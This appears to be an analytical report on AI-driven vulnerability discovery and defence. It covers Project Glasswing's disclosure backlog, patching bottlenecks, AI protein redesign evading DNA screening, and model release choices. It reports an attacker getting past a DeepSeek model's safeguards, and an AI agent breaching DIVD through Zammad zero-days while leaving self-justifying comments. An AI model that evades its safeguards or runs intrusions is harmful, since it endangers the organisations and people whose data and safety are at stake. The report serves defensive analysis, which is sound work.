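Operators have reasons to apply fixes slowly. SANS (2026), an American organisation that trains security staff, warns that applying many fixes at once is risky, especially in large enterprises. A faulty update can stop a hospital's systems, just as an attack can. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that existing update cycles "were not built for this environment", as IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes Microsoft's November fixes as part of an "AI-induced patch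 surge".

Some operators learn that their systems are vulnerable only when someone tells them. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), staffed mostly by volunteers, scans the internet for vulnerable systems and notifies their owners for free. DIVD sent notices about 509,098 internet addresses in 2024, 90,304 in 2025 and 4,033 in its 2026 count. The number depends heavily on which flaws turn up, so the fall doesn't prove that DIVD has lost capacity. But DIVD reported that its temporary funding would end in 2026. Operators that rely on such warnings should record who funds them.

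### Project Glasswing as a test of the map

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received the Mythos Preview model. According to its launch announcement, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* reports that about 150 more organisations were due to join from June. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a wider scheme for verified security professionals.

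The project greatly increased what the first link in the chain could do and left most of the others unchanged, so it is a good test of where the chain is weak.

In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Anthropic gave no total for the partners' fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this work reached users.

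There are better records for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found had no fix yet. On 22 May it broke down the serious ones:

- Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 flaws were of high or critical severity.
- People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, 1,094 of them as high or critical.
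- Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers.
- Maintainers had fixed 75.

The 530 include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had fixes, according to the status page quoted by Openwall (2026), host of an open-source security mailing list. The next table uses these all-severity counts.

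| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws found | Reported and still open | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | At most 1,499 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

The November count is the latest available. By then, maintainers had fixed about 0.6 per cent of the candidates.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly so that they could design fixes. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. Many maintainers are volunteers, and even a careful report from Anthropic requires somebody to read it, change the code and test the result.

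In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and the system was overloaded. By September the first reason no longer explained much, because the 90 days for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had ended by 20 August. On 8 September the ledger, Anthropic's public register of findings, listed 202 flaws as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Even if all of these came from the earlier reports, 1,147 of the 1,596 flaws, or 72 per cent, were still open.

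The second reason has some support. Patrick Garrity, who has followed the project for VulnCheck, traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger, which is updated occasionally and in large batches. Garrity's verdict is harsh, and his employer sells information about software flaws, but his higher count supports Anthropic's case.

He also doubts that the flaws are very dangerous, because attackers have used only two of the 442. That rate, 0.45 per cent, is about twice the 0.23 per cent that Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026. The two figures come from different records, and two cases are too few to show that attackers use these flaws more often than others, but they certainly don't show that attackers use them less often. Few of the flaws should be exploited anyway if the project does what it is meant to do and gets them fixed before attackers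 find them.

People also dispute how many of the candidates are real. Anthropic's claimed rate of true positives has risen to 94.2 per cent, but the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The two results may not be comparable, because Anthropic's rate comes from reviewed findings, while many maintainers now receive unchecked ones. Curl is also a hard test, because so many tools had already scanned it. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to check it. The ledger hides the project and type of each flaw until there is a fix, which protects users but prevents outsiders from testing the claims about most of the findings.

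### The backlog rule

The queue in front of maintainers grows by the number of flaws reported minus the number fixed. Reports also leave the queue when the finder withdraws them or somebody recognises them as duplicates, so the full rule is:

Open reports at the end = open reports at the start + new reports − fixes − reports withdrawn or closed as duplicates

Between 8 September and 2 November, the queue grew from 2,096 to 4,866, while the number of fixes rose by 15. Anthropic therefore sent at least this many new reports:

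4,866 − 2,096 + 15 = 2,785

The true number could be as high as 4,611, because the ledger also gained 174 withdrawn findings and 1,652 duplicates, and maintainers may have received some of those before they were withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Even at the lower figure, Anthropic sent about 186 reports for every recorded fix. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November and fixes had continued at the same rate, clearing the queue would have taken almost 49 years.

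The 49-year figure is too unreliable to plan around, because the ledger misses fixes and many of the open reports are probably duplicates or mistakes. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. But even if the true rate of fixing were ten times the recorded rate and half the reports were worthless, the queue would take more than two years to clear.

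The slowest stage sets the pace of the whole process. Each week in this period, Anthropic added about 1,500 candidates and about 590 ledger entries, and recorded about two fixes. The largest backlog was the more than 30,000 candidates that had not reached the ledger, most of them presumably waiting for triage. Faster triage alone would mostly move this backlog to the maintainers, so the size of a backlog is a poor guide to where to spend money.

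The new duplicates show another problem with a long queue. While a report waits, somebody else may find the same flaw, and the work of finding and checking it a second time is wasted. The harm is greater if that person is an attacker.

### Which investments help

More reports can reduce the number of fixes. As an invented example, suppose a maintainer has 20 hours a week and checks every report before fixing anything. Checking a report takes her one hour, writing and testing a fix takes eight, and half of the reports are real.

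| Reports a week | Hours spent checking | Hours left for fixing | Flaws fixed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A better model for finding flaws would make her week worse. A paid colleague who did the checking would let her fix 2.5 flaws a week, however many reports arrived. A similar overload may have affected the projects Anthropic scanned, where recorded fixes fell from about seven a week between May and September to two a week afterwards. Slow record-keeping could also explain the drop.

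In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort the results themselves. They can control when the work arrives, which helps maintainers who want the reports and have time for them, but the scanner does not give anyone more time.

Companies that repair their own code have done much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The severity of those flaws is unknown, and Anthropic has an interest in reporting a high number. Still, Anthropic's models helped find flaws in both cases, and the company attributes the difference largely to the fact that enterprises can change their own code without going through volunteers. Funding maintainers, reviewers and tested draft fixes would therefore probably help open-source software more than funding further searches for flaws.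 Anthropic's initial promise of credits was worth up to 25 times its donations.

If maintainers worked faster, operators would be the next bottleneck. Clearing 4,866 open reports within a year would mean about 94 more fixes a week, spread over many programs. Because each fix also helps attackers, users who can't keep up might be worse off for a time. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by IT Brew, says it is an open question how much organisations with few resources will benefit from Project Glasswing. In *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026), the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM also considers small and medium-sized firms especially vulnerable. A small clinic gains more from automatic updates than from the discovery of another thousand flaws.

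### Defences that do not wait for a fix

Isolation limits what an intruder can reach. Suppose a hospital has 200 computers on one network, and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of breaking in, which would give access to all of them. The expected loss is 40 computers. If faster patching halves the chance of a break-in, the expected loss falls to 20. If the hospital instead divides the network into ten equal parts that an intruder can't cross between, the expected loss falls to four. These figures are invented and assume perfect barriers. Intruders do get through real barriers, often because administrators reuse passwords. But isolation still limits the damage from zero-days, flaws for which no patch exists yet.

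An attack on a supplier to Flemish local governments in November 2026 showed what can happen when basic defences are missing. 444.hu's *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (2026) reports that an amateur with little technical skill got past the weak safeguards of a DeepSeek model and connected it to an AI assistant. The assistant wrote code to exploit known flaws in older software and blocked only 41 of 5,800 commands. The supplier had not encrypted its files or separated its customers' data, so one poorly protected server exposed the data of 1.2 million residents of 82 municipalities.

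The same attacker targeted more than 50 other organisations in Belgium, France and Switzerland, including banks and insurers. Those that required a second proof of identity, accepted connections only from approved addresses and checked requests on the server kept him out. These organisations were probably better run in other ways too, so the protections may not fully explain why he failed. But none of these protections depends on someone first finding and fixing a particular flaw.

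Limiting privileges means giving each program and user only the access they need. A helpdesk program, for example, does not need to control the whole computer it runs on. An intruder who takes over the program needs a second flaw to go further. This makes an attack harder, though a capable AI agent may find the second flaw as well.

Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent a program from reading or writing parts of memory it shouldn't. Many browser and kernel exploits rely on such memory errors. Google reported in 2024 that the share of flaws in its Android system caused by these errors had fallen from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent, largely because programmers wrote new code in safer languages. A safe language doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to check a password. Rewriting old programs also takes years, so these languages protect future software more than the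 hospital's current systems.

A filter in front of a server can block an attack while the operator waits for a fix. In *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, Fastly criticises another provider for switching on such a filter for PHP2Shell before the agreed disclosure date. Anyone could send test requests, see which ones the filter blocked and infer the flaw. Fastly sells a competing service, and the other provider's customers were presumably safer for having the filter early. But people behind other filters or none were at risk, so the timing of a filter matters beyond the customers it protects.

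### The attack on DIVD

On 21 September 2026 an attacker used an AI agent to break into DIVD. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the agent used two zero-days in Zammad, a helpdesk program. The first let it run code without logging in, and the second gave it full control of the computer. Exploiting both took seconds. The agent then reached other services and copied data.

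No fix existed for either flaw on the day of the attack or ten days later, so the first seven links of the map could not have repaired the software in time. A routine upgrade would still have helped, because the first flaw, though still unrepaired, could not be exploited in versions 7.0.0 to 7.1.3. DIVD advised users to move to version 7 or take the program offline.

DIVD reportedly detected the attack after 19 minutes and responded after 19 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* dates the first suspicion to 24 September, but DIVD's case list shows the case opened on 22 September, which fits those times better.

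DIVD described the agent as "loud and very very messy". It disrupted one of its own attacks by guessing passwords at the same time, and it left comments in its scripts justifying its actions. A quieter attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer than 19 minutes.

Detection was already fast compared with the response. Halving the detection time would have saved less than ten minutes, while isolating the affected computer within an hour of the alert would have saved about 18 hours. An intruder as fast as the PaperCut attacker could have finished long before DIVD responded.

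DIVD says that the attacker did not get deeper into its systems, and credits both its segmented network and its staff's actions after detection. Given the 19 hours, the segmentation was probably a major reason he was contained at first. He still obtained volunteers' email addresses and possibly other contact details, which criminals could use to impersonate DIVD staff.

How quickly an organisation can contain an attack depends partly on who has the authority to act. Tim Burke, who runs an IT services company, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations should decide in advance who may isolate systems, restrict accounts and block connections. Disconnecting a hospital computer at night could interrupt treatment, so an administrator may hesitate to do it without a doctor's agreement. The hospital can decide beforehand which machines staff may disconnect at once and which require a call to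 the ward first. Software could disconnect the first group automatically, though it would sometimes act on false alarms.

### Systems that cannot be patched quickly

For some equipment, operators take months to install a fix or cannot install one at all. A medical device may have to wait for a maintenance visit, and the older refrigeration controllers that failed in French supermarkets no longer received fixes. Ji says many providers of critical infrastructure find it very hard to repair flaws.

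Better flaw-finding can make such equipment less safe for a while. Suppose a technician updates a scanner every 180 days and fixes appear at random times, so each fix waits an average of 90 days to be installed. If researchers publish four relevant fixes a year, the scanner has on average 4 × 90/365, or about one, publicly known but unpatched flaw at any time. If AI raises the number of fixes to 12 a year, the average rises to about three. Once the manufacturer stops providing updates, the number of unpatched flaws keeps growing.

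Protection for these systems therefore has to come from what surrounds them. SANS advises organisations to keep industrial systems and administration pages off the internet, replace default passwords and use strong login checks. The researchers who found the attack on the Lantronix decoy recommend dividing networks so that attackers can neither reach such devices nor use them to reach anything else. The second half of that advice is easy to forget because an old scanner may hold no valuable data but still give attackers a convenient route to computers that do.

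An assessor would give the scanner its own row on the hospital's map, listing the manufacturer as responsible for writing the fix and the hospital's network staff as responsible for keeping attackers away until the next visit. If the manufacturer needs remote access for maintenance, the staff can open the connection for the appointment and close it afterwards.

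## Protein design and DNA screening as a biological example

Biologists routinely order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want, which the supplier then makes and ships. Many suppliers first check whether the order could help someone produce a toxin or a dangerous virus. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that freely available AI software could redesign harmful proteins so that these checks did not reliably detect them. The Microsoft-led team also helped repair the checks. The case went through the same stages as many software flaws, from discovery and private warning to repair and publication, but the delays between stages were very different.

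### How screening works

DNA carries the instructions for making proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Most proteins are harmless, but some are poisons and others help viruses enter human cells.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a review from July 2026, describes two kinds of check on orders. Software compares the ordered sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known toxins and pathogens. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away.

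The first check works only if a dangerous sequence resembles something in the database. That was reasonable to assume when anyone who wanted a toxin had to copy one from nature. Protein design software can propose a different chain of amino acids that should fold into nearly the same shape as the natural toxin, which Microsoft's researchers call "paraphrasing" a protein. The capability is dual-use because biologists use the same software to look for medicines.

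### What the researchers tested

According to a Microsoft podcast, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found the weakness in 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. The workshop prompted them to look, just as a conference talk had prompted the drug-discovery team to reverse its own software.

The full study covered 72 harmful proteins, including the poison ricin and proteins that help viruses infect people. The researchers generated about 76,000 designs and ran them through screening software, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned versions. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, noted that some tools already detected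 the redesigned sequences reliably and others did not.

After the companies updated their screening tools, average detection rose to 72 per cent, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. GlobalSpec gives 97 per cent, but only for the most dangerous designs. The two figures are compatible because the updates focused mainly on designs that were likely to keep the original protein's function. The higher figure is a better measure of security, because missing a design that would not work does no harm and flagging it wastes time.

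That still leaves 3 per cent of the most dangerous designs undetected. In software, such a miss rate would give little protection, because an attacker can try a thousand variants on his own computer without anyone noticing. But someone who orders DNA submits each design to a supplier who has his name and address. Suppose he orders three designs because he doesn't know which will work, and each has a 3 per cent chance of passing. If the chances are independent, all three pass with probability 0.03³, or about one in 37,000. The true probability is higher because the chances are not really independent, since designs of the same protein may share whatever feature the software overlooks.

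### Why a missed design is not a weapon

The researchers did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins. Because a protein can have the right predicted shape and still do nothing, nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been toxic.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later laboratory study using harmless proteins. The study suggested that the design software may not be good enough to change a protein so much that updated screening misses it while keeping the protein working. This is reassuring, but it covers only the software and proteins tested. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* adds that researchers have confirmed the function of only some redesigned proteins in the laboratory.

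An attacker with a working design and the DNA for it would still have to produce enough of the protein, keep it intact and get it to victims. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed even the central laboratory tasks, with or without AI.

How much a missed design matters therefore depends on who has it. The five criminals from the hospital example have no laboratory skills, so the DNA would be useless to them. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA without placing an order. Screening matters most for someone in between, such as Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher. He has the skills and a university laboratory but depends on a supplier, so getting the order filled may well be his main obstacle.

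James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and one of the study's authors, says in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". Twist, a large DNA supplier, has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. But Twist is known to screen orders, so anyone planning an attack would have reason to avoid it. A low number of attempts is also less reassuring when one success could do enormous harm.

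### Testing the repaired tools again

In July 2026, much the same team reported a harder test of the updated tools, in which the software was given only pieces of each sequence. The test set had 5,505 sequences for harmful proteins, most of them redesigned, and 1,036 for harmless ones. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

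The researchers scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of harmful and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly, FP is the number of harmless sequences it flags, and FN is the number of harmful sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that guesses scores about 0. In an invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that labels 90 of each correctly scores 0.8, while one that flags all the harmful sequences and half of the harmless ones scores 0.58. In one of the more difficult parts of the test, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

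False alarms matter because almost every customer is harmless. If a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, staff have to check about 1,000 innocent orders to find the malicious one. At an hour each, this would take one person about six months. Like the maintainers of open-source software, a supplier with too many alarms will either fall behind or start to check them carelessly.

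The retest used only designs that at least three of the four tools had caught in the first study, so it provides little information about the designs that got through that study's screening. Several authors work for companies that sell screening tools or DNA. These authors had good reasons to take part, since nobody else could have updated the tools, but an independent group should repeat the test.

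Wittmann and colleagues also warn that existing tools would become ineffective if design software could make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Current software seems largely unable to do this. They propose screening sequences by predicted function instead of by similarity. *Beyond sequence similarity*, from May 2026, argues that this is feasible because only a small fraction of possible proteins can function at all, and physical and chemical rules constrain those that do. It proposes starting with toxins, which are easier to recognise than the more complex ways in which a pathogen causes disease. As of July, no such tool was ready for use. Some orders may also contain too little information to judge on their own, and the supplier would then have to consider the customer and their other orders.

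### From discovery to publication

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the weakness and write a technical report |
| Ten months of private work | The team tests and repairs the tools with their makers and distributes the update to DNA suppliers worldwide |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a first version of the paper |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |
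| July 2026 | The team publishes the retest |

Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates the technical report to 27 October 2023, and Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the ten months of private work. More than a year passed before the first public version appeared, whereas people who find software flaws usually allow 90 days before disclosure.

The long silence was risky because the design software was already public and others could have made the same discovery, as separate teams did with PHP2Shell. No rediscovery or leak is known in this case, perhaps because so few people were looking. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy paper from June 2026, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

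The researchers described the weakness as the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. The label fits, but a zero-day in a browser can give an attacker control of the computer, while this one only weakened one check along the path to harm. The fix was also easier to distribute than the PHP fix, which operators had to install on every server. Updating a few screening tools protects every supplier that uses them.

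Researchers usually publish the details of a software flaw after a fix is out. Wittmann's team published its general results but withheld sensitive data, which only approved applicants can obtain from the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). This arrangement is called tiered access. The restriction makes sense even after the repair, because the designs could still be useful to someone who found a supplier that does not screen. It also means few people can check the study in detail, much as outsiders cannot examine most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger.

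### The defences around an order

| Defence | Who has to act | Weakness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in design software | Its developers | Users can change open-source software |
| Sequence checks | DNA suppliers | Some suppliers do not screen |
| Customer checks | Suppliers and equipment makers | Standards differ, and checking takes staff time |
| Control of benchtop machines | Manufacturers | New US rules do not cover machines already in use |
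| Border inspection | Customs officers | US officers lack standard ways to identify suspect material |
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories and health agencies | Someone has to fall ill first |
| Treatments and vaccines | Drug makers and hospitals | Development and manufacture are slow |

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants developers to build protections into protein design tools. Developers of biological models can also leave data about dangerous pathogens out of training, but this protection may not last once a model's weights are public, because others can train the model further on the missing data.

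Gammack calls current screening an "honor system" and says suppliers that skip the checks may take orders away from those that do them. There are also many suppliers to cover, about 34 per cent of them in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It argues that a screening rule in America alone would reduce the risk but leave customers free to order elsewhere.

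*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers and makers of benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and 90 per cent of those would catch a particular order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random would be stopped 72 per cent of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen would never be stopped. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with openness, since a public list of suppliers with poor screening would put pressure on them to improve but also show bad actors where to order.

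Benchtop machines let a laboratory make DNA itself, so no outside supplier sees the sequence. US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends that the machines' manufacturers check their customers and have sequences screened before the machines make them. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, from February 2026, describes free software that works on such machines and keeps the customer's sequence private. With free screening, suppliers would have much less excuse not to screen, although somebody still has to investigate the sequences it flags. The paper predicts that advances in protein design will gradually make this system less effective too.

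Later defences are weaker than their number in the table suggests. A tube of synthetic DNA looks like any other laboratory sample, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* points out that US officers can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

### The law in late 2026

The White House issued a national screening policy on 5 November 2026 to replace a framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must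 not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. NIST will also send test orders to suppliers, so they can no longer qualify just by declaring that they screen.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. The rules take full effect in October 2027. 王 (2026) adds in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, that NIST has much to do before then without assured funding. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace older benchtop machines,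 but they don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get what they need.

Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, a Senate bill introduced in January under which the Commerce Department would have to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and in mid-November NTI was still calling on Congress to combine the two and pass the result. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported mandatory screening in an open letter in June. It would cost their companies little, because DNA suppliers would do the screening. But suppliers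 such as Gammack's want it too, since a general rule would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

The US experience also shows that a rule can require technology that is not yet ready. From 13 October 2026, the older standard would have required suppliers to detect dangerous sequences by their function as well as their similarity to known ones. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote 11 days before that date that the promised guidance had not appeared. In July, Wittmann's team had found no function-based screening tool ready for use, so suppliers would have struggled to comply reliably. The November policy makes NIST responsible for deciding which sequences count as dangerous.

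The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, which includes new biosecurity safeguards according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. Member states agreed a position on part of the package in June, but that part covers modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*. The main regulation was still a proposal when a committee of the Austrian parliament debated it on 7 October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), so European suppliers had no new duties under it yet.

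UK guidance published in 2024 recommends that suppliers screen but does not require it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. This is plausible for large exporters, but less so for small suppliers with only local customers.

### Comparing the timelines with software

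In software, a capable model can remove most of Ta, the attacker's time. In an invented biological example, a lone researcher needs 60 days to design a protein, 30 to obtain the DNA, 300 for laboratory work and 60 to prepare an attack. Cutting the design stage to one day reduces the total from 450 days to 391, or 13 per cent. If a supplier then refuses his order and he needs 200 days to find another source, the total rises to 591. Screening could therefore add more time than AI saves.

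This works only while the laboratory stages stay slow. Better AI advice or automated laboratories could shorten them, and an assessor would then have to re-estimate Ta.

Td, the time until most targets have protection, is harder to compare. Software defenders usually start from a known flaw. For a new pathogen, they may not know what they need to protect people against until somebody falls ill. If Ts is the time from the attack to its discovery, and Tv the time from then until most people have a vaccine or treatment, then:

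Td = Ta + Ts + Tv

Period of exposure = Td − Ta = Ts + Tv

Ta cancels out, so slowing the attacker doesn't shorten the exposure after a successful attack unless defenders use the extra time to prepare. It does delay the harm and may prevent it.

Tv can be very long. Regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses took longer. By comparison, Chainguard published packages with the PHP fix about 12 hours after the first public leak.

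| Difference from software | Effect on Ta | Effect on Td |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill | Much longer | No direct effect, but more time to prepare |
| Suppliers can see attempts to buy DNA | Longer if they refuse | Shorter if a report leads to an early warning |
| A few tools serve many suppliers | Longer after an update | Short for suppliers that screen, unlimited for those that don't |
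| Vaccines need development, trials and production | No direct effect | Months or years longer |
| Screening needs laws to reach every supplier | Shorter while gaps remain | Years longer |

The last row is based on the history of US policy on DNA screening. *Is that DNA dangerous* reports that a US advisory board recommended in 2006 that federally funded researchers buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. The government acted on the recommendation 18 years later, and its current policy will not take full effect until 2027.

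For a contagious disease, the number of victims also grows during Ts. If cases double every five days, one case becomes 256 after 40 days and 4,096 after 60, so discovering the outbreak on day 40 instead of day 60 would reduce the number of cases at discovery sixteenfold. A toxin does not spread from person to person, so surveillance does less to limit an attack with one, and quick diagnosis and treatment matter more. Most worries about pandemics therefore fall outside the scope of the Microsoft study, which tested individual proteins and not whole viruses.

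Some biological harm is also permanent. Nobody can reverse a death or recall a spreading virus, whereas a hospital with good backups can restore its files after a ransomware attack, even if patients suffer in the meantime. Two cases with the same period of exposure can therefore do very different amounts of damage, so an assessor should not compare them by duration alone.

AI can also help shorten Td. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have designed proteins that attach to influenza virus and to the virus that causes COVID-19. Such proteins could help detect a pathogen or become treatments, though any treatment must still be tested in trials and manufactured. Defences that work against many diseases, such as protective equipment and better ventilation, can be in place before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins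 University, quoted by 王, thinks DNA screening is necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

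## Deciding what to release, to whom and when

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai all had models that could write exploits, and released them differently. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public but kept its strongest cyber functions for a few testers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay. Each choice affected how soon attackers could act (Ta), how soon defenders could protect themselves (Td), and what everyone else lost by waiting.

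### The options

| Option | Attackers' time | Defenders' time | Benefits forgone | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Depends on rivals and thieves | No help from the model | Nearly all | Yes |
| Managed access | Longer, unless a selected user misuses or leaks it | Shorter for selected users and their customers | Those of everyone outside the group | Mostly |
| Staged release | Longer until each stage opens | Shorter for each new group in turn | Those of the later groups, for a time | Until the last stage |
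| Hosted access for all, with safeguards | Short for anyone who gets round the safeguards | Shorter for most, with some refusals | Legitimate work that the safeguards block | Mostly |
| Open weights | No wait for anyone with suitable hardware | Shorter for anyone able to run the model | Almost none | No |

A developer can move down this table at any time but cannot move back up from the last row. The choices in the middle rows are mostly reversible, but closing a customer's account does not take back an exploit the customer has already written. Withholding a model also does lasting harm if an attacker uses a flaw that the model would have helped someone fix.

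Open release is permanent, so waiting can be worthwhile even when immediate release looks beneficial on average. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring a net benefit of $100 million if the model proves harmless and a net loss of $300 million if it proves dangerous. If the chance of danger is 20 per cent (all figures are invented), publishing today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or $20 million on average. Suppose the developer could also host the model for three months first, which would lose $10 million of benefits but reveal whether the model is dangerous. It could then publish the weights only if the model is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10, or $70 million on average. If the three months reveal nothing, the developer has lost the $10 million for no gain.

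### What a three-month head start buys

Suppose a developer has a model that turns fixes into attacks and expects open-weight models to match it in 4 to 7 months. The developer is considering giving selected defenders access for three months before selling access to everyone. Rivals should not cut this head start short, because they are expected to need more than three months to catch up, but theft or better tooling could. If attackers had a 10 per cent chance each month of getting the capability by such means, the expected head start would be about 2.6 months.

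The developer can use Anthropic's figures for the repair queue. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629, which left 4,458 open. The 629 patches are almost three times the number marked as fixed in the company's ledger, which evidently lags behind. Since 22 May, maintainers had patched about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, clearing the open reports would take almost four years, which is far too long. At the ledger's rate of about five fixes a week over the same period, it would take about 17 years.

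To allow for slow installation, let r be the number of patches a week, H the length of the head start and h the time in which half of the remaining systems install a patch. If maintainers release patches at a steady rate, the average share of systems that have installed each one by the end of the head start is:

s = 1 − (1 − 0.5^(H/h)) / (0.693 × H/h)

Multiplying r, H (in weeks) and s gives the equivalent number of flaws closed on every system. With 23 patches a week (r), a head start of 13 weeks (H) and a half-life of 30 days, s is 58 per cent. The other rows change one input at a time.

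| Case | Patches released | Equivalent flaws closed everywhere | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month head start | 299 | 174 | 3.9% |
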